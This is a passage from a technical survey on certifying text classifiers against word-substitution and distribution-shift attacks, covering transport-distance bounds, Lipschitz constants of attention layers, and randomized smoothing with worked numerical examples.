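The solution is to sort the texts by radius and apply the budget to the smallest radii first until it runs out. If it runs out partway through a text, the attacker moves only a fraction of that text's weight. Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) with this calculation, a "fractional knapsack problem", for the case where the exact distance from each input to a misclassified one is known. A certified radius is never larger than the exact distance, so using it instead cannot lower the calculated error, and the result is still a valid upper limit. This last step is derived from their result and is not a published theorem about text.

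Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews have radius 0, 150 have radius 0.05, 250 have radius 0.10 and 500 have radius 0.20. The average budget is again 0.02 per review, or 20 in total.

1. The 100 reviews with radius 0 count as errors and cost nothing.
2. The 150 reviews with radius 0.05 cost 7.5, which leaves 12.5.
3. The remaining 12.5 pays for 125 reviews with radius 0.10.

The worst-case error is therefore at most 375 reviews, or 37.5%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.02 is 90%, because every positive radius is at least 0.05, but the guaranteed population accuracy for the same value of 0.02 is only 62.5%.

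If a paper reports certified accuracy at only one radius r, a simpler bound is available. Changing the labels of certified texts that make up a share s of the population requires moving the population's texts an average distance of at least s · r, so s is at most ε/r. The worst-case error is therefore at most the share of texts not certified at r, plus ε/r. In the example, r = 0.10 gives 25% + 20% = 45%, which is valid but looser than 37.5%.

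The simpler bound has an advantage when the population of interest is all future reviews, rather than the 1,000 in the test set. The alternative is to make ε large enough to cover the distance between the sample and its population. For vectors with m coordinates, that distance can shrink as slowly as N<sup>−1/m</sup> with sample size N, according to Kuhn and colleagues. With 300 coordinates, halving it at that rate would take 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, times as many samples. The simpler bound uses the share of texts certified at a fixed radius r, which a random sample of 1,000 estimates to within about three percentage points whatever the number of coordinates. Adding ε/r to the uncertified share then limits the error on any population within ε of the one sampled.

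### When loss and error disagree

Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors. The guarantee for average cross-entropy is valid, but using it to compare two classifiers can favour the one that makes more errors. Suppose a news story has three possible labels. One classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so it labels the story correctly with a loss of 1.08. Another gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51, so it mislabels the story but has a lower loss, 0.71.

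Le and colleagues prove that this problem affects almost every loss. Ranking classifiers by worst-case loss always gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case error only if the loss has one fixed value for correct answers and a higher one for wrong answers. These values may depend on the correct label, but the gap between them must be the same for all labels. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition because it keeps falling as a correct answer becomes more confident. They also prove that, for cross-entropy and several other common losses, there are cases at any positive budget in which a classifier with a worst-case error near 100% has a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error of zero.

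These theorems allow any population and any scoring function, so they show that bad rankings are possible but not how common they are. Le and colleagues found examples among trained networks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the network with higher accuracy under attack also had higher cross-entropy for all three orders of budget. They also built more extreme cases around single, deliberately chosen images.

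They developed a two-stage attack to measure error directly. For each correctly classified image, the search takes up to 16 small steps towards each of the most likely wrong labels. Once the label changes, the search repeatedly halves the gap between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one, and keeps the closest misclassified image it finds. A linear programme then divides the budget among all the images. At least one optimal solution splits the weight of at most one image, as in the knapsack calculation.

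Dividing the budget well makes a large difference. An earlier attack for distributional budgets left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.71% accuracy at order 2. Le and colleagues kept that attack's search method, but also ran it at a larger budget, refined the results by halving and then optimized the weights, which cut accuracy to 31.42%. Their own search reduced it to 25.19% and gave the lowest accuracy at order 2 on all 18 networks they tested. At order infinity, an established suite called AutoAttack did better on the three networks where they ran it, though on CIFAR-10 it took 104 minutes, compared with four for their search.

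This attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and certified radii give a lower bound through the same knapsack calculation. Running both on one text classifier would show how much of the gap between the bounds comes from weak certificates or weak attacks, but the image experiments cannot show how large that gap would be for text.

### Experiments with text

The experiments on text measure accuracy on a second dataset, not over a transport ball of texts. In *Distributionally Robust Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis*, Li, Li and Zhang (2021) trained a classifier on film reviews from IMDB and tested it on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Accuracy was 83.60% on IMDB and 73.64% on Rotten Tomatoes. They then added a step intended to make the classifier robust to such shifts, and the best version reached 82.45% on Rotten Tomatoes.

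The formula from Li and colleagues takes the worst case over populations that give weight only to texts already possible in the training population. This constraint only allows texts to be reweighted, so it is not a Wasserstein ball, where a transport plan can turn them into new texts. Li and colleagues describe their two populations as non-overlapping, so the formula does not cover the shift they tested. In the program, the added step projects the network's internal features onto a ball or a simplex (the lists of non-negative numbers with a fixed total). This limits the features of each review separately and does not search for a worst population.

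The improvement may still be real, since 19 of the 20 versions Li and colleagues tried beat 73.64% on Rotten Tomatoes. But each figure comes from a single run, and accuracy shows no clear pattern as the radius grows. With one type of ball, it was 81.13% at radius 2, 75.75% at radius 5 and 82.45% at radius 10. A simpler model without the added step had already reached 77.7%. Most versions also did better on IMDB itself, so limiting the features may have helped training in general. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set and proved no bound, although they call some of their results "certified test accuracy".

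Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, do use a Wasserstein ball, but it contains populations of tasks. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each task in their theory is a linear regression with its own vector of d weights, and an attacker may shift the distribution of these vectors by a 2-Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. For a single layer of simplified attention, they bound the worst-case loss by

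present loss + C<sub>1</sub> ρ √(d/m) + C<sub>2</sub> ρ²/√N,

plus a small remainder, where m is the size of each attention head and N is now the number of examples in the prompt. They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows in proportion to √m. The bound supports this only while its middle term dominates. The last term does not depend on m, so for a fixed number of examples it eventually stops a larger model from gaining any more guaranteed robustness.

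They also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters on a safety task and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flips at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples on the safety task, this share was 0.44 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.59 for one with 3 billion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that flipping labels "does not correspond exactly to a Wasserstein-2 ball" and call the experiment a qualitative stress test. Also, when half the labels in a two-label task are wrong, the examples carry no information about which label is which. A model that still scores above 70% must be relying on what it learned in training, such as the meaning of the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the theory does not describe that kind of robustness.

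Transport distances have also helped to train classifiers against word substitutions. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) used attacks such as TextFooler to create altered versions of some training texts. They added a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between the network's features for the original texts and those for the altered ones. They tried three main distance measures, including optimal transport and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of the features after a mathematical transformation.

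On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy to 13.8%. Training with the transport penalty raised this accuracy to 28.6%, and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty raised it to 39.0%. Against PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary-like database, the two penalties did almost equally well, with 37.4% and 37.8%. Formento and colleagues found transport training unstable and effective only for a narrow range of settings, so they mainly used maximum mean discrepancy. One possible reason they give is that training computes the transport plan on small batches rather than the whole dataset.

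Neither penalty yields a certificate, because both compare two clouds of features without matching each altered text to its original. Suppose an attack gave every positive review the features of a negative one, and vice versa. With equal numbers of each, the two clouds could be identical and the transport distance between them zero, while the classifier got every altered review wrong. Formento and colleagues recognise that their penalties ignore the classes and suggest accounting for classes in future work. A penalty that did so would still compare groups of texts, so it would not prove that any particular review keeps its label.

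## Certificates from a bound on the model's sensitivity

One way to certify a single review is to divide the margin between the predicted label and the runner-up by an upper bound on how much that margin can shrink per unit of transport distance. The result is a certified radius in that distance. The difficulty is finding a bound small enough to be useful.

### The rule and its proof

Let g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label, and let m be its value for the original text x. Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L, so it changes by at most L per unit of transport distance. If W(x, x′) is less than m/L, then

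g(x′) ≥ m − L · W(x, x′) > m − L · (m/L) = 0.

The predicted label therefore still scores higher than the rival. If there are several rivals, each has its own m and L, and the certified radius is the smallest ratio m/L. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the same rule for edit distance.

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores, which can be much smaller than the sum of their separate constants. Suppose two labels have the weights (3, 4) and (3, 3). Their separate constants are 5 and about 4.2, which add up to about 9.2, but the weights differ only by (0, 1), so the margin has a constant of 1. Using the sum would make the certified radius about nine times too small.

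### A linear classifier on averaged word vectors

The simplest case is a classifier that averages the word vectors of a text and gives each label a score that is linear in the average. Let w be the weights of the predicted label minus those of the rival. The margin is then w · x̄ plus a constant, where x̄ is the average vector. The word score w · z has a Lipschitz constant of |w|, so by the dual form the margin changes by at most |w| · W(x, x′), which gives L = |w|. No smaller constant works for all possible vectors, because moving one word's vector parallel to w changes the margin by exactly |w| · W(x, x′).

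If the model has |w| = 2 and a margin of 0.28 on the earlier example, "clever plot and sharp dialogue", the certified radius is 0.28/2 = 0.14, or a total substitution cost of 0.7 across the five words. The certificate covers replacing "clever" with "smart", at a cost of 0.4, but not with "incisive", at 0.8.

For this classifier, the exact worst case over a synonym list is also easy to compute. Each word contributes separately to the average, so replacing a with b changes the margin by w · (b − a)/n regardless of the other words. The attacker therefore does best by choosing the most damaging synonym for each word independently. With four synonyms for each of 20 words, finding the worst case takes 80 calculations, although there are about 10<sup>14</sup> possible texts.

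Suppose the list allows "smart" or "incisive" for "clever", and "incisive" for "sharp". Suppose also that the product w · z falls by 0.1 when "smart" replaces "clever", by 0.3 when "incisive" replaces "clever", and by 0.2 when "incisive" replaces "sharp". The text with the smallest margin is "incisive plot and incisive dialogue", at 0.28 − 0.5/5 = 0.18, so all six texts that the list allows are safe. The sensitivity rule certifies only three of them, including the original. For the text with the smallest margin, which is at distance 1.3/5 = 0.26, the rule allows for a loss of 2 × 0.26 = 0.52, more than five times the true loss of 0.10.

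### What is lost by ignoring direction

The gap arises because the rule replaces w · (b − a) with |w| · |b − a|, as if every swap pointed in the most damaging direction. In 300 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/√300, or 0.058, with w, so the rule overestimates the effect of a typical random swap by a factor of about 17. If the attacker can choose the worst of eight random directions, the factor is still about 12. Real synonyms do not point in random directions, so these figures only indicate the rough size of the overestimate.

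A bound computed for the specific text can give a larger certified radius. For texts of equal length, the optimal plan pairs each word a<sub>i</sub> of the original with one word b<sub>i</sub> of the new text, and the margin falls by the average of w · (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>). Let s be the largest loss of margin per unit of distance when any word of this text is replaced by any other word in the vocabulary. The margin then falls by at most s · W, and s is never larger than |w|. Finding s for a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words means checking 10 million pairs, which takes little time. If the steepest replacement in the example is "sharp" to "dull", at 1.4 per unit, the radius rises from 0.14 to 0.20 and the rule certifies five of the six texts. This refinement is derived from the pairing formula and is not a published theorem, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention a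 similar one, which replaces the general constant of their embedding layer with a local constant for the sentence.

The Growth Bound Matrix (2025) and S-GBT (2026) instead bound the effect of each input coordinate separately. In the linear case, their bound on the change is the sum of |w<sub>k</sub>| · |b<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>k</sub>| over the coordinates k. This sum never exceeds the rule's bound, |w| · |b − a|, but it ignores cancellation between coordinates. Suppose w is (1.6, 1.2) and a swap moves a word by (0.24, −0.32). The true effect is zero, the coordinate bound is 0.77 and the rule's bound is 0.80. For random vectors with many coordinates, the coordinate bound is about 64% of the rule's bound, while the true effect is usually a few per cent of the rule's bound.

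Coordinate bounds are therefore most useful when the permitted swaps are known in advance, as with a synonym list. A transport ball allows movement in any direction, including along w, where the coordinate bound equals |w| · |b − a|. The worst case over all directions thus gives the original constant.

The averaging argument also works if a small neural network replaces the linear scores. The average vector moves by at most W, so any Lipschitz constant for the network also holds for the transport distance. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) summarises the standard calculation for such networks. A matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, common activation functions have a constant of 1, and the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product may be far larger than the true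 constant, but finding the exact value is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks.

### Attention as a map between distributions

Attention is harder to bound because each word affects how much the layer uses every other word. To update word i, an attention layer gives each word j a weight proportional to exp((Ax<sub>i</sub>) · x<sub>j</sub>), where A is a learned matrix and the weights add up to 1. It then averages the word vectors x<sub>j</sub> with those weights and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix V.

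*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) represents a text as the transport distance does, as a distribution with equal weight on each word vector. For each word, attention reweights the vectors by their similarity to that word, converts each vector to the value that the layer will average, and replaces the resulting distribution with its mean. The means for all the words form a new distribution, so attention is a map from distributions to distributions. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs.

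In a later paper, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, prove that this ratio is finite in 1-Wasserstein distance if all vectors lie in a bounded region. Their limit is the product of

- the number of coordinates d,
- the Lipschitz constant of the step that converts vectors to values,
- and 2(G<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2</sub>) · D/ε.

Here G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub> measure how fast the unscaled attention weight changes with each of its two inputs, D is the diameter of the region, and ε is the smallest possible unscaled weight.

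The formula gives large numbers even for a mild layer. With A and V equal to the identity, vectors of length at most 1 and the 768 coordinates of the BERT-base model, it gives at least 8 × 768 × e<sup>2</sup>, or about 45,000. This is partly because Vuckovic and colleagues measure the distance between vectors by adding up the coordinate differences. Converting to straight-line distance can introduce a factor of √d, which they consider probably avoidable. The approach has the advantage of allowing the two texts to have different lengths. A separate result covers one fixed word attending to either of two texts, and limits the change in that word's output by the transport distance between the texts.

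### Why the vectors must be bounded

Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if word vectors can be arbitrarily long. Suppose one word's vector is zero. All its dot products are then zero, so it gives every word the same weight and its output is the plain average. If that vector changes slightly, the weights shift towards words on one side, and the average moves with them. The rate of change grows with the variance of the other words' vectors, which has no upper limit.

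The effect appears with three words on a line at 0, s and −s, with A and V equal to 1. If the first word moves by a tiny amount, its output moves about (2s<sup>2</sup> + 1)/3 times as far. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since only one word moves, the transport distance between the outputs is at least this factor times the distance between the inputs.

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the weights from the squared distance between transformed vectors instead of their dot product, and by transforming both words with the same matrix. This version has a finite constant for any fixed text length, however long the vectors are. Vuckovic and colleagues bound a similar version directly in 1-Wasserstein distance. For 200-word texts and 768 coordinates, their bound is about 130,000 when the conversion to values has a constant of 1. Doubling the text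 length raises it by only about 4%.

The alternative is to keep dot products and bound the length of the vectors. Kim and colleagues warn that the constant then depends on the size of the region, and that each layer's region depends on the layers before it. Castin and colleagues point out that transformers already partly solve this problem, because their normalization layers rescale the vectors entering attention to a length of at most some R that depends only on the normalization settings.

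### The bound for bounded inputs

For vectors of length at most R, Castin and colleagues state that one attention layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>) exp(2‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. The theorem is for the 2-Wasserstein distance and follows calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues (2023). The certificate needs the 1-Wasserstein distance, but a short derivation gives the same constant there.

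An output vector can change because its own word moves or because the rest of the text changes. The first effect is at most ‖V‖‖A‖R<sup>2</sup> times the distance the word moves. To bound the second effect, note that the unscaled attention weights lie between exp(−‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>) and exp(‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>). Applying the dual form to the weighted average then shows that the output changes by at most ‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>) exp(2‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>) · W. The sum of the two limits is at most the published bound. The exponential factor allows for a single word that gets far more attention than all the others.

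Castin and colleagues also have a bound that grows with the number of words n but has no exponential:

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖<sup>2</sup>R<sup>4</sup>(4n + 1) + n)<sup>1/2</sup>.

This bound compares texts position by position, using the square root of the sum of squared movements. Multiplying the bound by √n gives a limit on how far the average output vector can move per unit of transport distance. The table compares the two limits for a 200-word text when ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are both 1.

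| Largest vector length R | Exponential bound | Length-based bound after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6 | 775 |
| 2 | 38,752 | 2,795 |
| 3 | 1.8 billion | 6,249 |
| 20 | about 10<sup>350</sup> | about 277,000 |

The proof of the length-based bound actually gives n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which lowers the values in the last column by 37% to 50%. The exponential bound is better only for very short vectors. Castin and colleagues found average vector lengths of roughly 15.5 and 21.5 at the attention layers they studied in two versions of BERT.

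Rescaling the vectors does not help, because A must grow to keep the same dot products, and both bounds depend on the product ‖A‖R<sup>2</sup>. For pretrained BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues report that a quantity no larger than this product is roughly 100 to 1,000. If the product is 100, the exponential alone is e<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>87</sup>, while the converted length-based bound is about 69,000 if ‖V‖ is 1. Castin and colleagues recommend the length-based bound for practical text lengths. The exponential is nearly unavoidable in a bound that must hold at every length, but the number of words in the texts that require it also grows exponentially with R<sup>2</sup>.

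### Masked attention needs a correction

Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each word attends only to itself and earlier words. Castin and colleagues state the same exponential bound for this case, and Meyer and colleagues repeat it. The bound holds for Wasserstein distances of any order from 1 upwards, with every word kept in its position. This version of the distance is the position-aware distance with a large penalty for moving words, so the theorem appears to provide what a certificate needs.

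A two-word text contradicts the formula. Let V be the identity and A zero, so each word gives equal weight to every word it can attend to. The first output is the first word, and the second output is the average of both words. If the first word moves by δ, the input moves an average of δ/2 per word. The outputs move by δ and δ/2, an average of 0.75δ. The average output movement is therefore 1.5 times the average input movement, which exceeds the formula's limit of 1.

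The ratio grows with length because the first word contributes to every later output. For n words in this example, it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5.9 for 200 words. Multiplying the exponential bound by this sum makes it valid for the 1-Wasserstein version, by the same argument as for unmasked attention. The correction is small compared with the exponential, but without it the certificate could be false. The length-based bound also holds for masked attention.

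### What several layers do to the radius

Suppose a classifier applies one unmasked attention layer, averages the outputs and uses the linear scores from the earlier example, with |w| = 2 and a margin of 0.28. If ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R all equal 1, the certified radius is 0.14/29.6 = 0.0047. In a five-word text, this allows a total substitution cost of 0.024, far below the 0.4 for replacing "clever" with "smart". In a 200-word text, it allows 0.95, enough for two such replacements. The certificate can therefore be useful for a long text when the model has a single attention layer with norms this small.

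With a second layer that has the same bound, the constants multiply to 874 and the total for 200 words falls to 0.032, too small to cover a single replacement costing 0.4. Covering one would require a text of about 2,500 words with two layers and about 74,000 with three. With 12 layers, the product is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the other parts of a transformer and assume that every layer's vectors have a length of at most 1.

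To certify the 200-word text against one replacement at distance 0.4, the whole network before the linear scores must have a constant of at most 70. Transformers usually add the output of each attention or feedforward step to its input, so a step with constant c has a combined constant of up to 1 + c. A 12-layer transformer has 24 such steps, so each would need a constant of about 0.19 or less, ignoring normalization.

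### Local measurements and trained limits

A general bound must cover the worst possible text, but models are probably much less sensitive to changes in most texts. Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate of change at one input, for individual attention layers of BERT and GPT-2. They used passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG News, with ten passages for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

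In most cases the local constant grew roughly as n<sup>1/4</sup>, where n is the number of tokens. Going from 2 to 100 tokens would then multiply it by 2.7, compared with 7.1 at the worst-case rate of √n. The constant grew as √n on artificial inputs built to make the layers sensitive. Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception on ordinary text. Its constant sometimes grew faster than √n because the length of its vectors also changed with the number of tokens.

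These measurements suggest that general bounds are pessimistic, but a local constant at the original text does not certify a classifier's robustness, because it describes infinitesimal movements and a word substitution is a jump to another vector. A proof needs a limit on the local constant everywhere along a path from the original text to each permitted text. This limit could be much smaller than the general bound, since it would use the actual words and attention weights. The measurements also cover only single layers, so they do not show how much multiplying the bounds of 12 layers overestimates the sensitivity of a whole classifier.

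Training can reduce the constant itself. Kim and colleagues divided their distance-based attention by its proven bound, which gives every attention step a constant of at most 1 in the norm they used. They then trained models to predict characters in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and measured the average loss on unseen text, where lower is better. With two layers, the loss was 1.246 for the constrained model and 1.061 for ordinary attention. The difference was much smaller between their best results, which were 1.029 for the constrained model with 16 layers and 1.017 for ordinary attention with eight.

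The constrained models thus lost little accuracy at this task once they were deep enough. But a constant of 1 for each attention step is too large for the certificate. Because each step's output is added to its input, the model's constant can double every time, reaching 65,536 after 16 doublings even without the feedforward steps. These experiments did not involve text classification or certified accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose at a constant of 0.19 per step.

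### A trained certificate for character edits

The sensitivity rule already works for a simpler type of classifier and a different distance. LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, certifies convolutional networks, which process a text through a sliding window. These networks take characters as input, sum the outputs from all positions, and compute linear scores from the sum. The distance counts edits to characters, not words.

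Edit distance applies only to the original characters, since the inner layers produce vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use a version for sequences of vectors, called the ERP distance. Replacing a vector costs the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting one costs its length. The ERP distance is the cheapest way to turn one sequence into the other without reordering it. Their theorem limits the change in the margin to the product of

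- the size of the weight difference between the two labels,
- a constant for each convolutional layer, found by adding the norms of the matrices in its window,
- the largest cost of a single character edit in the embedding,
- and the number of edits.

Training uses these constants to produce a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The certified radius is then the margin rounded down, so one run of the classifier gives both the label and the certificate. Interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits through the network, needs inputs of fixed length, so it cannot directly handle insertions and deletions.

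Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on SST-2, IMDB and a collection of fake news stories, as well as on AG News, where, as mentioned earlier, it certified 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Across the four collections, they report certificates at distances of one and two, and verification four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with earlier methods. The certificates are deterministic proofs, so they have no sampling error. However, one or two character edits are too few for many word substitutions. Changing "clever" to "smart", for example, takes six.

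The theorem can also give a certificate based on movement in embedding space. If the same network is applied to word vectors and the factor for the largest cost of one edit is left out, the product of the remaining factors limits the change in the margin per unit of ERP distance. For texts of equal length, the ERP distance is at most the sum of the distances between words in the same position. That sum equals the number of words times the position-aware distance with a large penalty for changing position. Dividing the margin by the product of the remaining factors therefore gives a certified limit on the total movement of the words. This certificate is derived from the published theorem, and the reported experiments do not test it.

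For example, suppose the layer constants and the size of the weight difference are all 1, and the margin is 0.9. Substitutions then cannot change the prediction if their distances, summed over all positions, total less than 0.9. Two swaps with a distance of 0.4 each are safe because they total 0.8. This limit is the same for a text of any length because the network adds up its results instead of averaging them.

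## Certificates from random replacement weighted by distance

Bounds on a network's sensitivity multiply from layer to layer, so they certify almost nothing for a deep transformer. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on randomly altered copies of a text, avoids this problem because its proof uses only the probabilities of the alterations. The proof therefore works the same way for a word-averaging model and a 12-layer transformer. If those probabilities depend on distances between words, the certified region can be a transport ball.

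### From votes to a proof

Let p<sub>A</sub> be the share of altered copies that get the winning label, and p<sub>B</sub> the share that get the runner-up. An attacker changes the text x to x′, so the classifier now votes on altered copies of x′. Suppose that no set of copies is more than F times as likely to come from one text as from the other. The winner's share is then still at least p<sub>A</sub>/F, and no rival's share is above F · p<sub>B</sub>. The label stays the same if

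p<sub>A</sub>/F > F · p<sub>B</sub>, which means F<sup>2</sup> < p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>.

With shares of 95% and 5%, F can be anything below √19, or about 4.4, however erratic the classifier is on individual copies. More noise makes the copies of two different texts harder to tell apart, which brings F closer to 1. It also makes each copy harder to classify, which lowers p<sub>A</sub>. Every method below has to balance these two effects.

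In practice, the shares are estimated from a sample. For each image in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi drew 1,000 copies to pick the label and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on p<sub>A</sub> at 95% confidence. They used 1 − p<sub>A</sub> in place of p<sub>B</sub>, which can only make the certificate smaller.

### Noise on the flow between pixels

Levine and Feizi scale an image's pixel intensities to add up to 1, and describe any change to the image as a set of flows between neighbouring pixels. For example, an attacker might change a row of three pixels from intensities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An optimal transport plan moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the third, two steps away, which gives a transport distance of 0.2. The same change can be described as a flow of 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and another of 0.1 from the second to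 the third, and the sizes of these flows also add up to 0.2.

This works for any two images if the distance between pixels counts horizontal and vertical steps. A transport plan can send each bit of intensity along a shortest chain of neighbouring pixels, and each step adds the same amount to the total flow and the transport cost. Opposite flows between the same two pixels cancel, which can only reduce the total flow. Conversely, any set of flows that turns one image into the other gives a way to move the intensity at a cost no greater than the total flow. The smallest total flow therefore equals the transport distance.

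The smoothing step adds random noise to every flow. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the noise. If its standard deviation is σ, shifting one flow by t changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>√2·t/σ</sup>. The noise on each flow is independent, so these factors multiply and the shifts add up in the exponent. For two images at transport distance ρ, F is at most e<sup>√2·ρ/σ</sup>. Putting this into the condition on F gives a certified radius of

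ρ = σ ln(p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>) / (2√2).

For example, σ = 0.01 with shares of 95% and 5% gives a radius of 0.01 × 2.94/2.83, or about 0.0104. No attacker can change the label by moving 1% of the image's intensity by one pixel, or 0.1% by ten pixels. Existing attacks used straight-line distance between pixels, which can be shorter by a factor of up to √2, so Levine and Feizi divided their certified radii by √2. This reduces the radius in the example to 0.0074.

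On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best setting was σ = 0.01. The smoothed classifier labelled 97.98% of the images correctly, and at least half of all images had a correct label and a certified radius of 0.0132 or more. Adding noise directly to the pixels and converting the result gave a median certified radius of at most 0.0062. Flow noise does less damage because it moves intensity between neighbouring pixels. In a 10-by-10-pixel square, independent pixel noise gives the total intensity a variance of 100σ<sup>2</sup>. With flow noise, only the 40 flows across the border change the total, so the variance is 40σ<sup>2</sup>.

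On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was only 0.000223, about one sixtieth of the radius on MNIST, and accuracy at that setting was 77.57%. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi also found that the smoothed classifier typically withstood actual attacks about a hundred times larger than its certified radius. This gap may be because the attacks are weak, the certificates are loose, or both. Training on attacked images protected better against large attacks than smoothing did, but it came with no proof.

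Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) later tested smoothing on heartbeat recordings, where intensity can move only forwards or backwards in time and the flows are easy to compute. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, they reported "limited success" on recordings that an attack had altered enough to fool the classifier. Smoothing recovered some correct labels when the alterations were small, but the gain levelled off beyond a distance of 0.06, where the altered recordings still looked almost the same as the originals.

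Their certified accuracies are also less reliable than they look. They report that certified accuracy stops falling once the radius passes 0.1, with σ = 0.01 and an average over 100 copies. But even if all 100 copies agree, we can conclude only that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 97% at 95% confidence, and their condition then gives a radius of 0.012. For the larger radii, they seem to have treated the sample average as the true share.

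### Why flows do not carry over to words

An MNIST image has 784 pixels and 1,512 pairs of neighbours, so adding noise to every flow is easy. Words have no such grid, though one could link each word to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and let weight flow along the links. The path between two words would then usually be longer than the straight line between them. The correction factor is at most √2 on the pixel grid, but for a network of words it would be the highest ratio of path length to straight-line distance over all pairs in the vocabulary, which could be large.

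The amount of noise is a more serious problem. Suppose each of 50,000 words has ten links of length 0.4 and, with shares of 95% and 5%, the certificate has to cover one swap along a link. The formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of about one word on every link. Since each word has ten links, its count changes by about three in either direction. A 200-word review would become a list of 50,000 counts, such as 2.7 for "walrus" and −3.1 for "tax".

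Levine and Feizi's noisy images can contain negative intensities too, but an image classifier can still process them. A word-averaging model could accept negative and fractional word counts, although the noise would overwhelm the review's own counts. A model that takes a sequence of words as input cannot process such counts, so the random alteration must produce another text.

### Replacing each word at random

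The natural choice is to replace each word independently, with a probability that falls with distance. Research on privacy already has mechanisms of this kind. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, examine one by Yue and colleagues, which replaces word w with word z with a probability proportional to

exp(−½ ε |w − z|).

A small ε means a lot of noise. For example, in a four-word vocabulary with the illustrative distances used earlier, "clever" is 0.4 from "smart", 0.6 from "sharp" and 0.8 from "incisive". With ε = 2, the mechanism keeps "clever" 37% of the time and replaces it with "smart" 25%, "sharp" 21% and "incisive" 17% of the time.

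If an attacker replaces w with w′, the exponential changes by a factor of at most exp(½ ε |w − w′|) for any output z. The sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 changes by at most the same factor, so the probability of z changes by a factor of at most exp(ε |w − w′|), which explains the ½ in the formula. A mechanism with this limit satisfies metric differential privacy, which means that the closer two inputs are, the harder it is to tell from the output which one went in. When the goal is to protect an author's privacy, the limit is meant to keep anyone from recovering the original word. In a certificate, the same limit serves as F. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) first used differential privacy for certificates, on images.

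Fernandes and colleagues use a different mechanism with the same guarantee. They add a random vector v to the word's vector and output the vocabulary word nearest to the sum. The noise v has density proportional to exp(−ε|v|), so its direction is uniformly random and its length averages m/ε in m dimensions. Choosing the nearest word cannot weaken the guarantee, because that step uses only the noisy vector, not the original word.

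The step from words to texts is also in Fernandes and colleagues. When the mechanism treats each word independently, the factors for the words multiply, so two texts that differ in several places have a factor of exp(ε × the sum of the word distances). This is true for any way of pairing the words of one text with those of the other, as long as nobody looks at the order of the output. The cheapest pairing gives the smallest factor. For two texts of n words each, the result is

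F ≤ exp(ε · n · W),

where n · W is the total substitution cost. For their two four-word texts at distance 2.816, ε = 1/16 gives an exponent of 2.816 × 4/16, so F is at most about 2.02.

### The certificate

Combining this limit with the condition on F gives a certificate for text. If the shares are p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, no substitution can change the label as long as

total substitution cost < ln(p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>) / (2ε).

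Both ingredients are published, but their combination is derived here rather than taken from a published theorem. With shares of 95% and 5% and ε = 2, the distance limit is 2.94/4, or about 0.74. In "clever plot and sharp dialogue", the certificate covers replacing "clever" with "smart" (distance 0.4), but not with "incisive" (0.8). It also doesn't cover changing both adjectives to get "smart plot and incisive dialogue" (total 0.9).

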